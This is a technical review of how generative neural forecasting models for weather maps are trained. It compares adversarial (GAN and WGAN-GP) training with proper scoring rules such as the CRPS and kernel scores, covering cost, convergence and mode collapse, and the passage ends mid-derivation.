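# Adversarial training and proper scoring rules for generative forecasting models: cost, stability and performance

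## What is a generative forecasting model, and what must its training achieve?

A generative forecasting model is a neural network that forecasts by sampling. It takes in past observations and a list of random numbers, and returns one possible future. New random numbers produce another future from the same past, and a few dozen such futures indicate what may happen and how likely it is. Many fields now want forecasts of this kind. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) lists weather and climate, flood risk, renewable energy, financial risk and epidemics among the areas where forecasters routinely issue probabilities.

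Weather services already sample possible futures by perturbing their best estimate of the current atmosphere and running a physical model forward from each version. A neural network has no physics to start from, so it must learn the width and shape of the spread of futures from past records. Two ways to teach it this are adversarial training, in which a second network learns to tell forecasts from real outcomes, and training on a proper scoring rule, a penalty that depends only on the forecast and the outcome.

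### From noise to an ensemble

The generator is the network that turns random noise and past observations into one forecast. Pacchiardi, Adewoyin and colleagues (2024) train such networks in *Probabilistic Forecasting with Generative Networks via Scoring Rule Minimization*, and one of their test problems makes a good running example. The task is to forecast a map of air pressure three days ahead, given today's map. Strictly, the map shows the 500 hPa geopotential, a measure of how high one must climb before the pressure drops to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. The maps use a coarse global grid of 32 by 64 points, so each map is a list of 2,048 numbers.

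The generator is a network h(z; past), where "past" is today's map and z is the noise, a list of independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The first half of the network compresses today's map into a much smaller representation. The network then adds z to that representation, and its second half expands the sum into a full map for three days later. Ten draws of z with the same past give ten different maps, which are the members of an ensemble.

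The chance that the value over Iceland falls below some threshold is roughly the share of ensemble members in which it does. More generally, the average of any quantity over the members estimates its average over the forecast distribution.

The probability density is another matter. To find the density at some particular map y, one would have to find every z that h turns into y, and then work out how strongly h stretches or squeezes the space around each of them. If h were invertible, and z as long a list as y, the answer would be

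p(y) = q(z) / |det ∂h/∂z|, with z = h⁻¹(y),

where q is the density of the noise and the determinant measures the stretching. A general-purpose network offers no inverse to evaluate. If z is shorter than 2,048 numbers, things are worse: the maps that h can produce then fill only a thin surface in the space of all maps, and an ordinary density does not exist. This rules out maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a probability model, since it consists of choosing the weights that make p(y) as large as possible on the recorded data.

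### One outcome for each past

Forecasting adds a difficulty because the generator must learn the whole distribution of outcomes that could have followed each past, but the record contains only one draw from each distribution. The training years in the example, 1979 to 2006, supply a little over 10,000 noon maps, each paired with the map from three days later. The atmosphere never returns to exactly the same state, so no past in the record has a second outcome.

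The most familiar way to train a forecasting network is to minimise squared error, and it fails here. Suppose that a past leads to −1 or +1 with equal probability. A forecast of a then has expected squared error

½(a − 1)² + ½(a + 1)² = a² + 1,

which is smallest at a = 0, a value that never occurs. On a pressure map the two outcomes might be a storm passing north of a coast and the same storm passing south of it. The forecast with the least squared error is the average of the two maps, a shallow smear of low pressure lying across both tracks. Squared error recovers the mean of the outcomes given the past and nothing else about them. A generator needs a loss that does the same job for the entire distribution.

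### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule S(P, y) is a penalty for issuing the forecast distribution P when the outcome turns out to be y. Lower is better. If outcomes really follow the distribution Q, the expected penalty is S(P, Q), the average of S(P, y) over outcomes y drawn from Q. The rule is proper if the true distribution always attains the minimum,

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for all P and Q,

and strictly proper if no other distribution attains it.

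Some plausible penalties fail this test. Suppose the chance of rain is 70% and the penalty is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). An honest forecast of 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a forecast of certain rain has 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. The rule is improper because the overconfident forecast gets the lower expected penalty. Squaring the gap makes the rule proper and gives the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The expected penalty is then 0.21 for the honest forecast and still 0.30 for the certain one.

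The scoring rule's divergence is the excess over the best attainable value, d(P, Q) = S(P, Q) − S(Q, Q). For a strictly proper rule it is zero when P equals Q and positive otherwise, so it is a kind of distance between forecast and truth, though it need not be symmetric. In the rain example, the certain forecast has a divergence of 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09, which equals (1 − 0.7)². The remaining 0.21 comes from the unpredictability of the weather, and no forecaster can remove it. Even a perfect model therefore has a positive average score, and two models' scores are comparable only on the same set of days, since some days are easier to forecast than others.

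In meteorology, the usual strictly proper rule for numerical outcomes is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It applies the Brier score to the forecast probability that the outcome lies at or below a threshold, and integrates the result over all thresholds. The table shows how much the choice of rule matters in the case of −1 and +1. It compares a correct generator, which draws −1 or +1 with equal chance, with one that ignores its noise and always returns 0.

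| Expected penalty | Correct generator | Always 0 | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error of the forecast mean | 1 | 1 | proper, not strictly |
| Squared error of each member, averaged | 2 | 1 | improper |
| CRPS | 0.5 | 1 | strictly proper |

Under the rule in the middle row, feeding noise z to an ordinary regression network will not produce an ensemble. The average squared error of the members equals the squared error of their mean plus their variance, so training can always lower it by shrinking the variance, and the network learns to ignore z. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that a forecaster does best under this rule by quoting the mean as if it were certain.

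Gneiting and Raftery also measured the effect of improper rules on real pressure forecasts. Their data were 16,015 records of sea-level pressure in the North American Pacific Northwest, each with a five-member ensemble forecast from two days before. The ensembles were too narrow, since the typical error of their mean was 3.30 millibars and their typical spread was only 2.13. Gneiting and Raftery replaced each ensemble with a bell curve around its mean, multiplied the spread by a factor r, and looked for the r with the best average score. The best r was 1.62 under the CRPS and 2.41 under the logarithmic score, −log p(y), so both favored wider forecasts. Under two improper rules, one using the density at the observed value and the other the probability within one millibar of it, the best r was 0.05 and 0.02. Tuning the forecasts by either rule would have removed nearly all the uncertainty from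 ensembles that already had too little.

Both rules are strictly proper, so optimizing either one would recover the true distribution if it were among the candidates. A bell curve with a rescaled spread is only an approximation, and the best approximation depends on the rule, which is why the two values differ (1.62 and 2.41). Gneiting and Raftery attribute the higher value to the logarithmic score's harsh penalty for outcomes that the forecast gave almost no probability. Waghmare and Ziegel note that such differences between proper rules can persist even with unlimited data. No generator matches the atmosphere exactly, so the choice of score affects what it learns.

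Proper scoring rules also work when the record has only one outcome for each past. Propriety means that, for any given past, the penalty averaged over all the outcomes that could have followed is lowest when the forecast is the true distribution. A generator that is right for every past therefore also minimises the average over pasts. Each recorded outcome is a random draw from the true distribution for its past, so the average penalty over the record is an unbiased estimate of the average over all pasts and outcomes. Waghmare and Ziegel give the exact theorem and its converse, which is that the strictly proper rules are the only ones for which minimising the average penalty always singles out the true conditional distributions.

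The theorem concerns expected values, but a record is finite. A flexible enough generator could reduce its CRPS on the training data to zero by memorising, placing every member for a given day exactly on that day's outcome. Using one set of weights for all days works against this, because changing the forecast for one past also changes the forecasts for similar pasts. Pacchiardi and colleagues also hold out the years 2007 to 2016 from training and use them to decide when to stop.

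### Calibration, sharpness and three measures

A forecast is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain are wet. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, which one can assess without seeing any outcomes. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A forecaster who issues the same historical range of pressures for every day of the season is well calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish one day from another. Gneiting and Raftery therefore state the goal as the sharpest possible forecasts subject to calibration. A proper score combines both qualities in a single number, and its expected value splits into a part for each. This decomposition was first established for categorical outcomes, and *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) extends it to arbitrary distributions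 under some additional conditions.

Pacchiardi and colleagues compare their models on three measures, the first of which is the calibration error. For a level α between 0 and 1, a forecast's credible interval is the interval that should contain the outcome with probability α. The gap at that level is the absolute difference between α and the fraction of outcomes that actually fall inside the interval. If the 90% intervals contain the outcome on 70% of days, the gap is 0.2. The calibration error is the median gap over 100 evenly spaced levels, and zero is perfect. A generator whose members have all collapsed to one wrong value scores about 0.5, because its intervals never contain the outcome. A generator whose intervals are so wide that they always contain the outcome also scores about 0.5, so the measure does not separate overconfidence from excessive caution. Because it is a median, it can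 also miss faults confined to the widest intervals, which are the ones that matter for extreme weather.

The other two measures concern only the mean of the forecast. The normalised root-mean-square error (NRMSE) is the typical distance between that mean and the outcome, divided by the range of the observed values. The coefficient of determination, R², is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where ŷ is the forecast mean and ȳ the average of all the observations. It equals 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for a forecaster who always answers ȳ, and it turns negative for anything worse than that. A network trained on squared error aims directly at a low NRMSE and a high R², so it makes a natural yardstick for the generators' means, but it has no spread to calibrate.

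All three measures work on one variable at a time. In the pressure example, they are calculated separately at each of the 2,048 grid points and then averaged. Shuffling the members of a good ensemble independently at every point would combine, for example, one member's value over London with another's over Paris. Each point would keep the same set of forecast values, so all three measures would stay the same, but the maps would turn into speckle that no atmosphere could produce. A good result on these measures is therefore no evidence that a generator has learned how pressure in one place is related to pressure in another.

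### Training without a density

Maximum likelihood is score minimisation with the logarithmic score, which requires a density that a generator lacks. Normalising flows provide one by using only invertible steps whose stretching of space is easy to compute. Pacchiardi and colleagues suspect that this restriction makes flows less efficient at representing spatial data. Diffusion models start from pure noise and remove it in many small steps. They learn these steps by score matching, which Waghmare and Ziegel show is equivalent to minimising the Hyvärinen score, another strictly proper rule.

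An unrestricted generator that produces a map in one pass has to learn from samples alone. In adversarial training, a second network, the critic, learns to tell these samples from real outcomes while the generator learns to make that harder, and the two are trained in alternating steps. Training on a scoring rule uses no second network. For each past in the record, the generator draws a few members, and the training program computes a score from them and the one recorded outcome, then adjusts the generator's weights to lower the score. The rule must be strictly proper and possible to estimate from a few members. The energy score and the kernel score qualify because they are averages of distances or similarities between pairs of maps.

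## How does adversarial training work, and why is it costly and unstable?

Adversarial training relies on estimating the distance between two distributions from samples alone. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it in 2014 as the generative adversarial network (GAN). *f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016) showed that the original GAN belongs to a large family of methods, and its derivation explains why a second network is needed.

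### From a divergence to a critic

Let q be the density of real outcomes and p the density of forecasts, leaving past observations aside for the moment. An f-divergence measures the gap between the two as

D(Q, P) = ∫ p(y) f(q(y)/p(y)) dy,

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. If p and q agree everywhere, the ratio is always 1 and the divergence is zero. Convexity ensures that it is never negative. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the divergence of the logarithmic score. The formula is useless as it stands, because a generator supplies no p and the record supplies no q.

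The way round this is to describe f by the straight lines that lie below it. The line with slope t that just touches f has height tu − f*(t) at the point u, where f*(t) is the largest value that tu − f(u) takes over all u. So f(u) ≥ tu − f*(t) for every t, with equality when t is the slope of f at u. Now put u = q(y)/p(y), let the slope vary with y, and call it c(y). Multiplying by p(y) and integrating gives

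D(Q, P) ≥ E c(Y) − E f*(c(X)),

with Y a real outcome and X a forecast. Both densities have disappeared. The right-hand side contains only averages, which a batch of outcomes and a batch of forecasts can estimate. The inequality holds for any function c, and it becomes an equality for c(y) = f′(q(y)/p(y)).

Nobody can compute that best function, since it contains the unknown ratio, so a neural network has to find it. This network is the critic. Training raises the right-hand side over the critic's weights, to bring the bound close to the divergence, and lowers it over the generator's weights, to bring the forecasts close to the outcomes:

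min over generators, max over critics, of E c(Y) − E f*(c(X)).

The original GAN corresponds to f(u) = u log u − (u + 1) log(u + 1), for which the objective becomes E log D(Y) + E log(1 − D(X)). Here D(y) lies between 0 and 1, and its best value is q(y)/(q(y) + p(y)), the probability that y is a real outcome if real outcomes and forecasts are equally common. Suppose it rains on 70% of days and the generator produces rain in 50% of its forecasts. The best critic then gives 0.7/1.2 ≈ 0.58 to rain and 0.3/0.8 ≈ 0.38 to a dry day, and the objective is −1.344. Because rain gets the higher value, training makes the generator produce it more often. The objective reaches its minimum, −log 4 ≈ −1.386, when the generator produces rain in 70% of its forecasts.

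In practice the critic is never optimal, so the generator minimises only a lower bound on the divergence. This bound can fall because of errors in the critic, even when the generator's distribution gets no closer to the true one. The gap is modest in small problems. Nowozin and colleagues fitted a single bell curve to a mixture of bell curves, where the best fit can be found by numerical integration. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the adversarial fit had a mean of 1.03, compared with 1.01 for the best fit. The choice of divergence mattered more than the critic's errors, as the best mean was 0.57 under one divergence and 1.58 under another. The best approximation depends on the choice of scoring rule in the same way.

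### The Wasserstein version

Every f-divergence depends on the ratio of the two densities, which is a problem when the distributions do not overlap. Suppose the outcome is always 0 and the generator always returns θ. The GAN's divergence has the same value for θ = 5 as for θ = 0.001, and drops only at exactly θ = 0. Its slope is zero at every other θ, so gradient descent cannot move θ toward 0. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) points out that this situation is likely for images, because real and generated images both lie on thin surfaces in the space of all pixel values, and two such surfaces hardly meet. A generator that produces pressure maps from a short noise vector has the same problem.

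When the critic easily recognises forecasts, log(1 − D) is nearly flat, so Goodfellow and colleagues trained the generator to raise log D(X) instead. This helps in practice, but the generator and critic no longer share one objective.

The Wasserstein GAN replaces the divergence itself. The Wasserstein distance is the least total work needed to move one distribution onto the other, counting probability mass times distance moved. In the example it is simply |θ|, which has a useful slope everywhere except at the solution. It can also be written as a maximum over critics,

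W(Q, P) = max over c of E c(Y) − E c(X),

provided that c is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its value never changes by more than the distance between two inputs. Without this limit the critic could multiply its output by a million and raise the maximum at will. No scoring rule has the Wasserstein distance as its divergence, as Pacchiardi and colleagues note, so this distance offers no direct way back to training without a critic.

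Enforcing the limit is the hard part. The first Wasserstein GAN clipped every critic weight to a small range. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that clipped critics learned only very simple functions, and that in a 12-layer critic the gradients grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer at each of the three clipping ranges they tried. They proposed a gradient penalty instead, and the result is WGAN-GP. A differentiable function is 1-Lipschitz exactly when its gradient never exceeds length 1, so they added to the critic's loss the term

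λ E (‖∇c(ŷ)‖ − 1)²,

where ŷ is a random point on the straight line between a real outcome and a forecast. The target is 1 because the best critic has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere that matters. This is an approximation, though. As Arbel, Bińkowski and colleagues (2018), in *On gradient regularizers for MMD GANs*, observe, the limit ought to hold everywhere and the penalty enforces it only on average, at the points that happen to come up.

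WGAN-GP still made a large practical difference. Gulrajani and colleagues drew 200 network designs at random and trained each on small images with both the WGAN-GP and original GAN losses. They measured image quality with the Inception score, where higher is better and a standard design of the time reached 7.24. WGAN-GP passed a threshold of 5.0 with 189 designs, compared with 42 for the original GAN. At 7.0, the counts were 109 and 6. They warn that they chose this set of designs to show where their method works, so the ratio would not carry over to other problems.

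### One round of training

For forecasting, the critic must receive the past observations as well as the map it scores. Otherwise, the generator could return a random map from the archive regardless of today's weather, and no critic could detect the problem. With the past observations included, one round of WGAN-GP on the pressure maps runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of, say, 64 days from the record, each with today's map and the real map y from three days later. Generate one forecast x for each day from fresh noise.
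2. For each day, blend the two maps in random proportion: ŷ = εy + (1 − ε)x, with ε uniform between 0 and 1.
3. Compute the critic's loss, c(x; past) − c(y; past) + 10(‖∇c(ŷ; past)‖ − 1)², average it over the batch, and adjust the critic's weights to lower it.
4. Repeat the steps above with new days and new noise until the critic has had five updates.
5. Draw another batch, generate forecasts, and adjust the generator's weights to lower the average of −c(x; past), leaving the critic as it is.

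The weight of 10 and the five critic updates are Gulrajani and colleagues' defaults. In the last step, the program differentiates the critic's output with respect to each of the 2,048 values in the forecast map and passes those derivatives back into the generator. The generator gets no other training signal, so the recorded outcomes affect it only through what the critic has learned from them. If the critic is poor, the generator is updated poorly even when the data are good.

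### Where the cost comes from

Most visibly, adversarial training needs extra memory and computation for a second network, the critic, which is often as large as the generator. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, use about 25 million weights for each network in their main comparison and mention an earlier image model with 18 million in the generator and 125 million in the critic. After training, the critic has no use in forecasting.

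The critic also does most of the computation. In the round above, it processes sixteen batches (five each of real, generated and blended maps, and one of final forecasts), while the generator processes six. Bińkowski and colleagues found that the critic's size affected running time far more than the generator's. Cutting the number of filters in the critic's first layer from 64 to 16 roughly doubled training speed.

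The gradient penalty also adds computation because the program must differentiate twice. It differentiates the critic with respect to the map to compute the penalty, then differentiates that calculation with respect to the critic's weights to reduce the penalty. Much of the software that makes very large networks practical to train cannot do the second differentiation. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025) lists PyTorch's tool for splitting a model across processors, gradient checkpointing and FlashAttention among the components that did not support it. The paper instead penalises the difference between the critic's values for a real video and for a slightly perturbed copy. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) uses a similar finite-difference approximation for the same reason.

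*AgentGarten* (2026), which adds an adversarial loss to a video generator, shows how to compute such penalties exactly without differentiating twice. Its critic consists of a pretrained network with frozen weights and a small trainable head. The derivatives of the frozen part do not depend on the weights being trained, so one ordinary backward pass and one forward pass of derivatives are enough. However, most of the critic can no longer adapt to the task, and applying the method to weather forecasting would first require a suitable pretrained network for weather maps.

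Adversarial training is harder to tune. Each network has its own learning rate, and the best rate for one depends on the other's, so the search has to cover pairs of rates. On the pressure maps, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried 6 learning rates for each scoring rule and 49 pairs for adversarial training. It also requires choosing the critic's design, the number of critic updates and the weight of the penalty, choices that don't arise without a critic.

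These searches are harder than their size suggests, because the generator's loss is a poor guide to which run went best. The loss is the average of −c(x; past), and c changes with every critic update. Adding 100 to every output of a Wasserstein critic leaves the critic's own loss unchanged, since the constant cancels, but lowers the generator's loss by 100. The original GAN has a fixed minimum of −1.386, but a critic that always outputs ½ produces the same number for any generator, so a value near the minimum may come from an excellent generator or from a useless critic.

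Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore could not use the adversarial loss on the held-out years to decide when to stop training or which settings to choose, as they did with scoring rules. They instead selected the adversarial runs by calibration and the accuracy of the mean. The Wasserstein objective, which is the difference between the critic's average values for real and generated samples, is a partial exception. Gulrajani and colleagues report that it appears to follow sample quality, unlike the original GAN's objective. It is still only as reliable as the current critic. To adjust learning rates automatically, Bińkowski and colleagues used a measure other than the training loss, a kernel-based distance between features of real and generated images. They compared each model with an earlier version and halved the rate after three checks in a row without improvement.

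### Why training can fail to converge

When gradient descent minimises a single loss, each step reduces that loss if the steps are small enough. In adversarial training, two networks push the same objective in opposite directions, and gradient steps can circle forever without converging. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) demonstrate this in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* with an example in which each network has one parameter. The real outcome is always 0, the generator always returns θ, and the critic is c(x) = ψx. With the Wasserstein objective, leaving out the Lipschitz limit for now, the value of the game is c(0) − c(θ) = −ψθ. The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0, where the generator is correct and the critic is flat.

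Suppose both parameters take simultaneous gradient steps of size h:

θ_new = θ + hψ,  ψ_new = ψ − hθ.

Squaring and adding, the cross terms cancel:

θ_new² + ψ_new² = (1 + h²)(θ² + ψ²).

Every step therefore multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 + h²), wherever training starts. With h = 0.1, the factor is √1.01 ≈ 1.005, and the distance grows by about 64% over 100 steps. A smaller step slows the growth but never reverses it. For the original GAN's loss, the forces near equilibrium are half as strong, so with the same step size the factor is √1.0025 and the distance grows by about 13% over 100 steps.

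If training starts with θ = 1 and a flat critic, the critic's slope turns negative, which correctly pushes θ down towards 0. The slope keeps steepening as long as θ is positive. After about 16 steps θ reaches 0, the correct value, but the slope is now at its steepest, slightly beyond −1, and pushes θ below 0. The critic's slope then has to reverse, and θ overshoots again in the opposite direction. A full cycle takes about 63 steps.

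In practice, GANs update the two networks in turn, which is less unstable than updating both at once. Mescheder and colleagues show that with alternating steps of moderate size, the parameters neither spiral outwards nor converge, and in their simulations the parameters cycled stably. Nowozin and colleagues had proved that their own algorithm converges, but only when the objective curves upwards in the generator's weights and downwards in the critic's near the solution. The function −ψθ is linear in each, so the proof does not apply.

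The example of a generator with a single possible output depends on the distributions having no density. For distributions with densities, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter had already proved that the unregularised GAN converges if it starts close enough to the solution. Mescheder and colleagues argue that the example still matters because images lie on or near thin surfaces, and at right angles to such a surface nothing pushes the critic's slope towards zero, just as in the example. Even when a density exists but concentrates near a surface, convergence can require impractically small steps.

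The Lipschitz limit does not solve the problem. With the slope confined between −1 and 1, the best critic's slope jumps between those two values whenever θ changes sign, and the critic cannot make that jump in a fixed number of updates. A Wasserstein GAN would converge if the critic reached its optimum before every generator update, but that would take far more computation than five updates. The penalty in WGAN-GP pulls the slope towards an absolute value of 1, so the generator keeps moving even when it is already correct.

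A penalty that pulls the critic's slope ψ towards 0 fixes this. Adding (γ/2)ψ² to the critic's loss changes its update to ψ_new = ψ − hθ − hγψ. With h = 0.1 and γ = 1, the distance from equilibrium is now multiplied by about √0.91 ≈ 0.954 per step on average, so roughly 1% of it remains after 100 steps. For full-sized networks the penalty is (γ/2) E ‖∇c‖². It is called R1 when the average is over real outcomes and R2 when it is over generated samples. The table gives Mescheder and colleagues' results for training that starts near the solution with small learning rates.

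| Method | Both distributions have densities | General case |
|---|---|---|
| Original GAN | converges | can fail |
| Wasserstein GAN | can fail | can fail |
| WGAN-GP | can fail | can fail |
| Original GAN with noise added to real and generated samples | converges | converges |
| Original GAN with consensus optimisation (a penalty on both networks' gradients) | converges | converges |
| Original GAN with R1 or R2 | converges | converges |

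The proofs assume that some setting of the generator's weights reproduces the true distribution exactly, an assumption no weather model will satisfy, and they apply only near the solution. Mescheder and colleagues also acknowledge that WGAN-GP had worked well in practice despite its place in the table, and they do not explain why. In their tests on two-dimensional data, R1 and R2 did only slightly better than WGAN-GP or no penalty at all. The gain was clearer on large image collections, where unregularised training soon collapsed and training with R1 remained stable.

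### Biased gradients

Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute part of the instability to biased gradients. They base this on a result from Bińkowski and colleagues that is easy to overstate.

If the critic is held fixed, the generator's loss is an average over generated samples. Bińkowski and colleagues prove that the gradient from a random batch of any size is then unbiased, meaning that its expected value is the gradient of the true average. This holds for almost all weight settings of nearly any network in use.

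The Wasserstein distance, however, is the value under the best possible critic, while training uses a critic learned from a finite number of samples. A learned critic can at most equal the best one, so the expected estimate is below the true distance unless the learned critic is perfect. When this shortfall varies with the generator's weights, as it generally does, the gradient of the estimate is wrong too. Bińkowski and colleagues prove that the estimate is biased and conclude that its gradient is "almost certainly" biased too.

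A small example shows how both statements can be true. Let the forecasts have the same distribution as the outcomes except for a shift of θ > 0, and let the critic's slope be either −1, which is correct, or +1. The true distance is θ, and its gradient is 1. Suppose noise in the critic's samples gives it the wrong slope 20% of the time. The gradient from a batch is exactly right for the critic being used, but its average over the critics that training might have produced is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. Larger batches in the generator's step would not change this average, but a better-trained critic would bring it closer to 1.

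So the bias comes from how the critic is learned and how many samples it has seen, and it vanishes as the critic approaches the best one. This helps explain the common practice of updating the critic several times for each generator update, and it means that a more accurate gradient takes more computation. The same bias arises in MMD-GANs, where the critic learns the features to which a kernel score is applied. Neither Bińkowski and colleagues' theorem nor Arbel and colleagues' later remark that such estimates are "invariably biased" gives the size of the bias in a realistic problem, so it is unclear how much of the observed instability it accounts for.

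Freezing the critic would remove the bias relative to that critic, but it would make training worse. In the one-parameter example, a generator that starts at θ > 0 and is trained against a frozen critic with slope −1 can lower its loss without limit by moving θ past the correct value and towards minus infinity.

### Mode collapse and ignored noise

Mode collapse is a generator's failure to produce the full range of real outcomes. In the storm example, where a storm may pass north or south of a coast, a collapsed generator would produce an ensemble in which every storm passes north. Collapse results from the way training proceeds. It cannot occur at the exact solution of the min-max problem, because the generated and real distributions are equal there.

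Huang and colleagues attribute it to the usual loss treating real and generated samples separately. The critic only has to find a boundary that separates real samples from generated ones, and the generator can then lower its loss by moving all its samples just across the nearest part of that boundary. The loss does not reward the generator for spreading its samples over all the places where real samples lie. They cite a proof by Ruoyu Sun and colleagues that the usual loss has exponentially many bad local minima of this kind.

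A standard test uses images made of three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 equally common combinations, or modes, for a generator to reproduce. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, an early convolutional GAN produced 99 of them, WGAN-GP 959 and the widely used StyleGAN2 940. *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) describes another problem, in which generators reach all the modes of the data but vary too little within each one because they map many different noise vectors to the same or nearly the same output.

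Forecasting makes this second failure more likely and harder to notice. The record contains one outcome for each past, and in the round described above the critic receives one forecast for each past, so it never compares two members of the same ensemble. Suppose that −1 and +1 are equally likely whatever the past, and that the generator does not use its noise but returns +1 or −1 according to some irrelevant detail of today's map, such as whether the last digit of one grid value is odd. All ten members of the ensemble for any given day are then identical. But among any group of similar days, half the forecasts are +1 and half are −1, just like the real outcomes. Unless the critic can pick out that digit, it cannot distinguish the pairs of past and forecast from real pairs, and the adversarial loss is as low as it can be.

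In principle, a sufficiently powerful critic would detect this generator's fault, because for each past the true distribution has two values and the forecast has only one. But a critic that can respond to the last digit of a grid value can also memorise a record of ten thousand days, and it will then recognise the recorded outcomes whatever the generator does. The CRPS detects the fault without a powerful critic, because it compares the members of an ensemble with each other as well as with the outcome. This generator's expected CRPS is 1, twice that of a correct generator.

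A common remedy in image generation is to give the critic a summary of how much the samples in a batch differ. It has limited effect even there, raising coverage in the digit test from 857 combinations to 881 in one earlier model. In forecasting, the samples in a batch usually come from different days, and the generator with the odd-digit rule varies correctly from day to day, so the summary would not reveal its missing spread. Showing the critic several members for the same past would reveal it, but the critic would then need several real outcomes for that past to compare them with, and no record has them.

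The fault occurs in weather models. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention earlier work by Alexander Bihlo, who trained a GAN on a similar forecasting task and found that it understated the uncertainty. Bihlo had to combine several separately trained GANs to widen the spread of the forecasts.

### How far newer losses have fixed this

Most of the theory above dates from 2016 to 2018, and GANs have improved since. Huang and colleagues set out to refute the view that GANs are inherently hard to train. Their model, R3GAN, combines R1 and R2 with a relativistic loss, which depends on the difference between the critic's values for a generated and a real sample. Because each generated sample is compared with a particular real one, the generator no longer benefits from moving all its samples across one boundary. Sun and colleagues proved that this loss has no local minima corresponding to dropped modes.

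The relativistic loss does nothing for convergence by itself. In the one-parameter example it differs from the usual loss only by a constant, so training goes round in the same circles. Huang and colleagues prove that adding R1 or R2 restores convergence near the solution. Their experiment with the digit images then shows how far such a proof can be from practice:

| Loss | Combinations produced, of 1,000 |
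|---|---|
| Usual loss with R1 | training diverged |
| Relativistic loss with R1 | training diverged |
| Usual loss with R1 and R2 | 693 |
| Relativistic loss with R1 and R2 | 1,000 |

According to the theory, R1 alone should have been enough. It failed for every penalty weight from 0.1 to 100, and the critic's gradient on generated samples grew out of control. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the generator being far from the solution early in training, when a penalty on real samples does not limit how steep the critic can become elsewhere.

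R3GAN reached a Fréchet inception distance of 2.75 on photographs of faces, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. This measure compares features of generated and real images, and lower is better. Most of R3GAN's improvement came from better networks. In a step-by-step comparison with shorter training runs, the new loss lowered the distance from 12.46 to 11.65, and a modern architecture then lowered it to 7.05. Huang and colleagues credit the loss with making training stable enough to allow the change in architecture. R3GAN's recall, a measure of variety, was higher than that of earlier GANs and similar to or slightly lower than that of diffusion models.

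In *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) trained transformer-based GANs reliably from small to very large sizes. They reported a distance of 2.18 on 256-pixel ImageNet images, using a quarter as many training epochs as strong one-step competitors. Simply enlarging the networks had made optimisation increasingly unstable and left the generator's early layers almost unused, so they supervised intermediate layers and adjusted the learning rate to the network's width.

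Tuning has become easier but is still necessary. R3GAN changes five settings on a schedule early in training, including the learning rate and the penalty weight. *Adversarial Flow Models* still tunes the scale of its penalties. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) is the closest to forecasting, as it trains a GAN with an R3GAN-type loss to predict an agent's future states from its current state and action. It experimented with values and schedules for the penalty weight before settling on a gradual decline from 0.05 to 0.005. Opinion on mode collapse is also divided, and *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) still calls it "the central concern with adversarial training".

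The evidence for the newer losses comes almost entirely from images, generated either unconditionally or for a given class. Each class has hundreds or thousands of real examples, from which a critic can learn how much the images should vary, whereas a weather record has only one outcome for each past. The relativistic critic compares one forecast with that one outcome, so the generator with the odd-digit rule would fool it as easily as before, and full coverage of 1,000 digit combinations does not show otherwise.

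## Why can energy and kernel scores be trained without a critic?

Adversarial training needs a critic network because the function that best distinguishes forecasts from outcomes depends on unknown densities. A kernel score uses a different measure of the gap between the two distributions, and the best critic for that measure is a difference between two averages. Samples are enough to estimate both averages, so the generator can be trained without first training a critic.

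### The kernel score and its divergence

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two maps are. One example is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which equals 1 for identical maps and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For a forecast distribution P and an outcome y, the kernel score is

S(P, y) = E k(X, X′) − 2 E k(X, y),

where X and X′ are independent forecasts for the same past. The outcome term, −2 E k(X, y), lowers the score when the forecasts resemble the outcome. The pair term, E k(X, X′), raises it when they resemble each other, so placing every member of the ensemble in the same spot has a cost.

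To find the score's divergence, let Y and Y′ be independent outcomes from the true distribution Q. The expected score of P is E k(X, X′) − 2 E k(X, Y). The true distribution's own score is E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(Y, Y′) = −E k(Y, Y′), and the excess is

d(P, Q) = E k(X, X′) − 2 E k(X, Y) + E k(Y, Y′).

This is the square of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Arthur Gretton and colleagues devised to test whether two samples come from the same distribution.

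In the earlier example, it rains on 70% of days and the generator produces rain in 50% of its forecasts. Let k be 1 if two days agree and 0 if they differ. Two forecasts agree half the time, and so do a forecast and the outcome, so the expected score is 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5. Two real outcomes agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so a correct generator has an expected score of 0.58 − 2 × 0.58 = −0.58. The squared MMD is the difference, 0.08. With this kernel, the score is twice the Brier score minus 1, so the squared MMD is twice the Brier score's divergence, which is (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04.

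The divergence is never negative if the kernel is positive definite, which means that it is an inner product of features. Each map x then has a list of features φ(x), possibly infinitely long, such that k(x, y) = φ(x)·φ(y). Substituting this into the divergence gives

d(P, Q) = ‖E φ(X) − E φ(Y)‖²,

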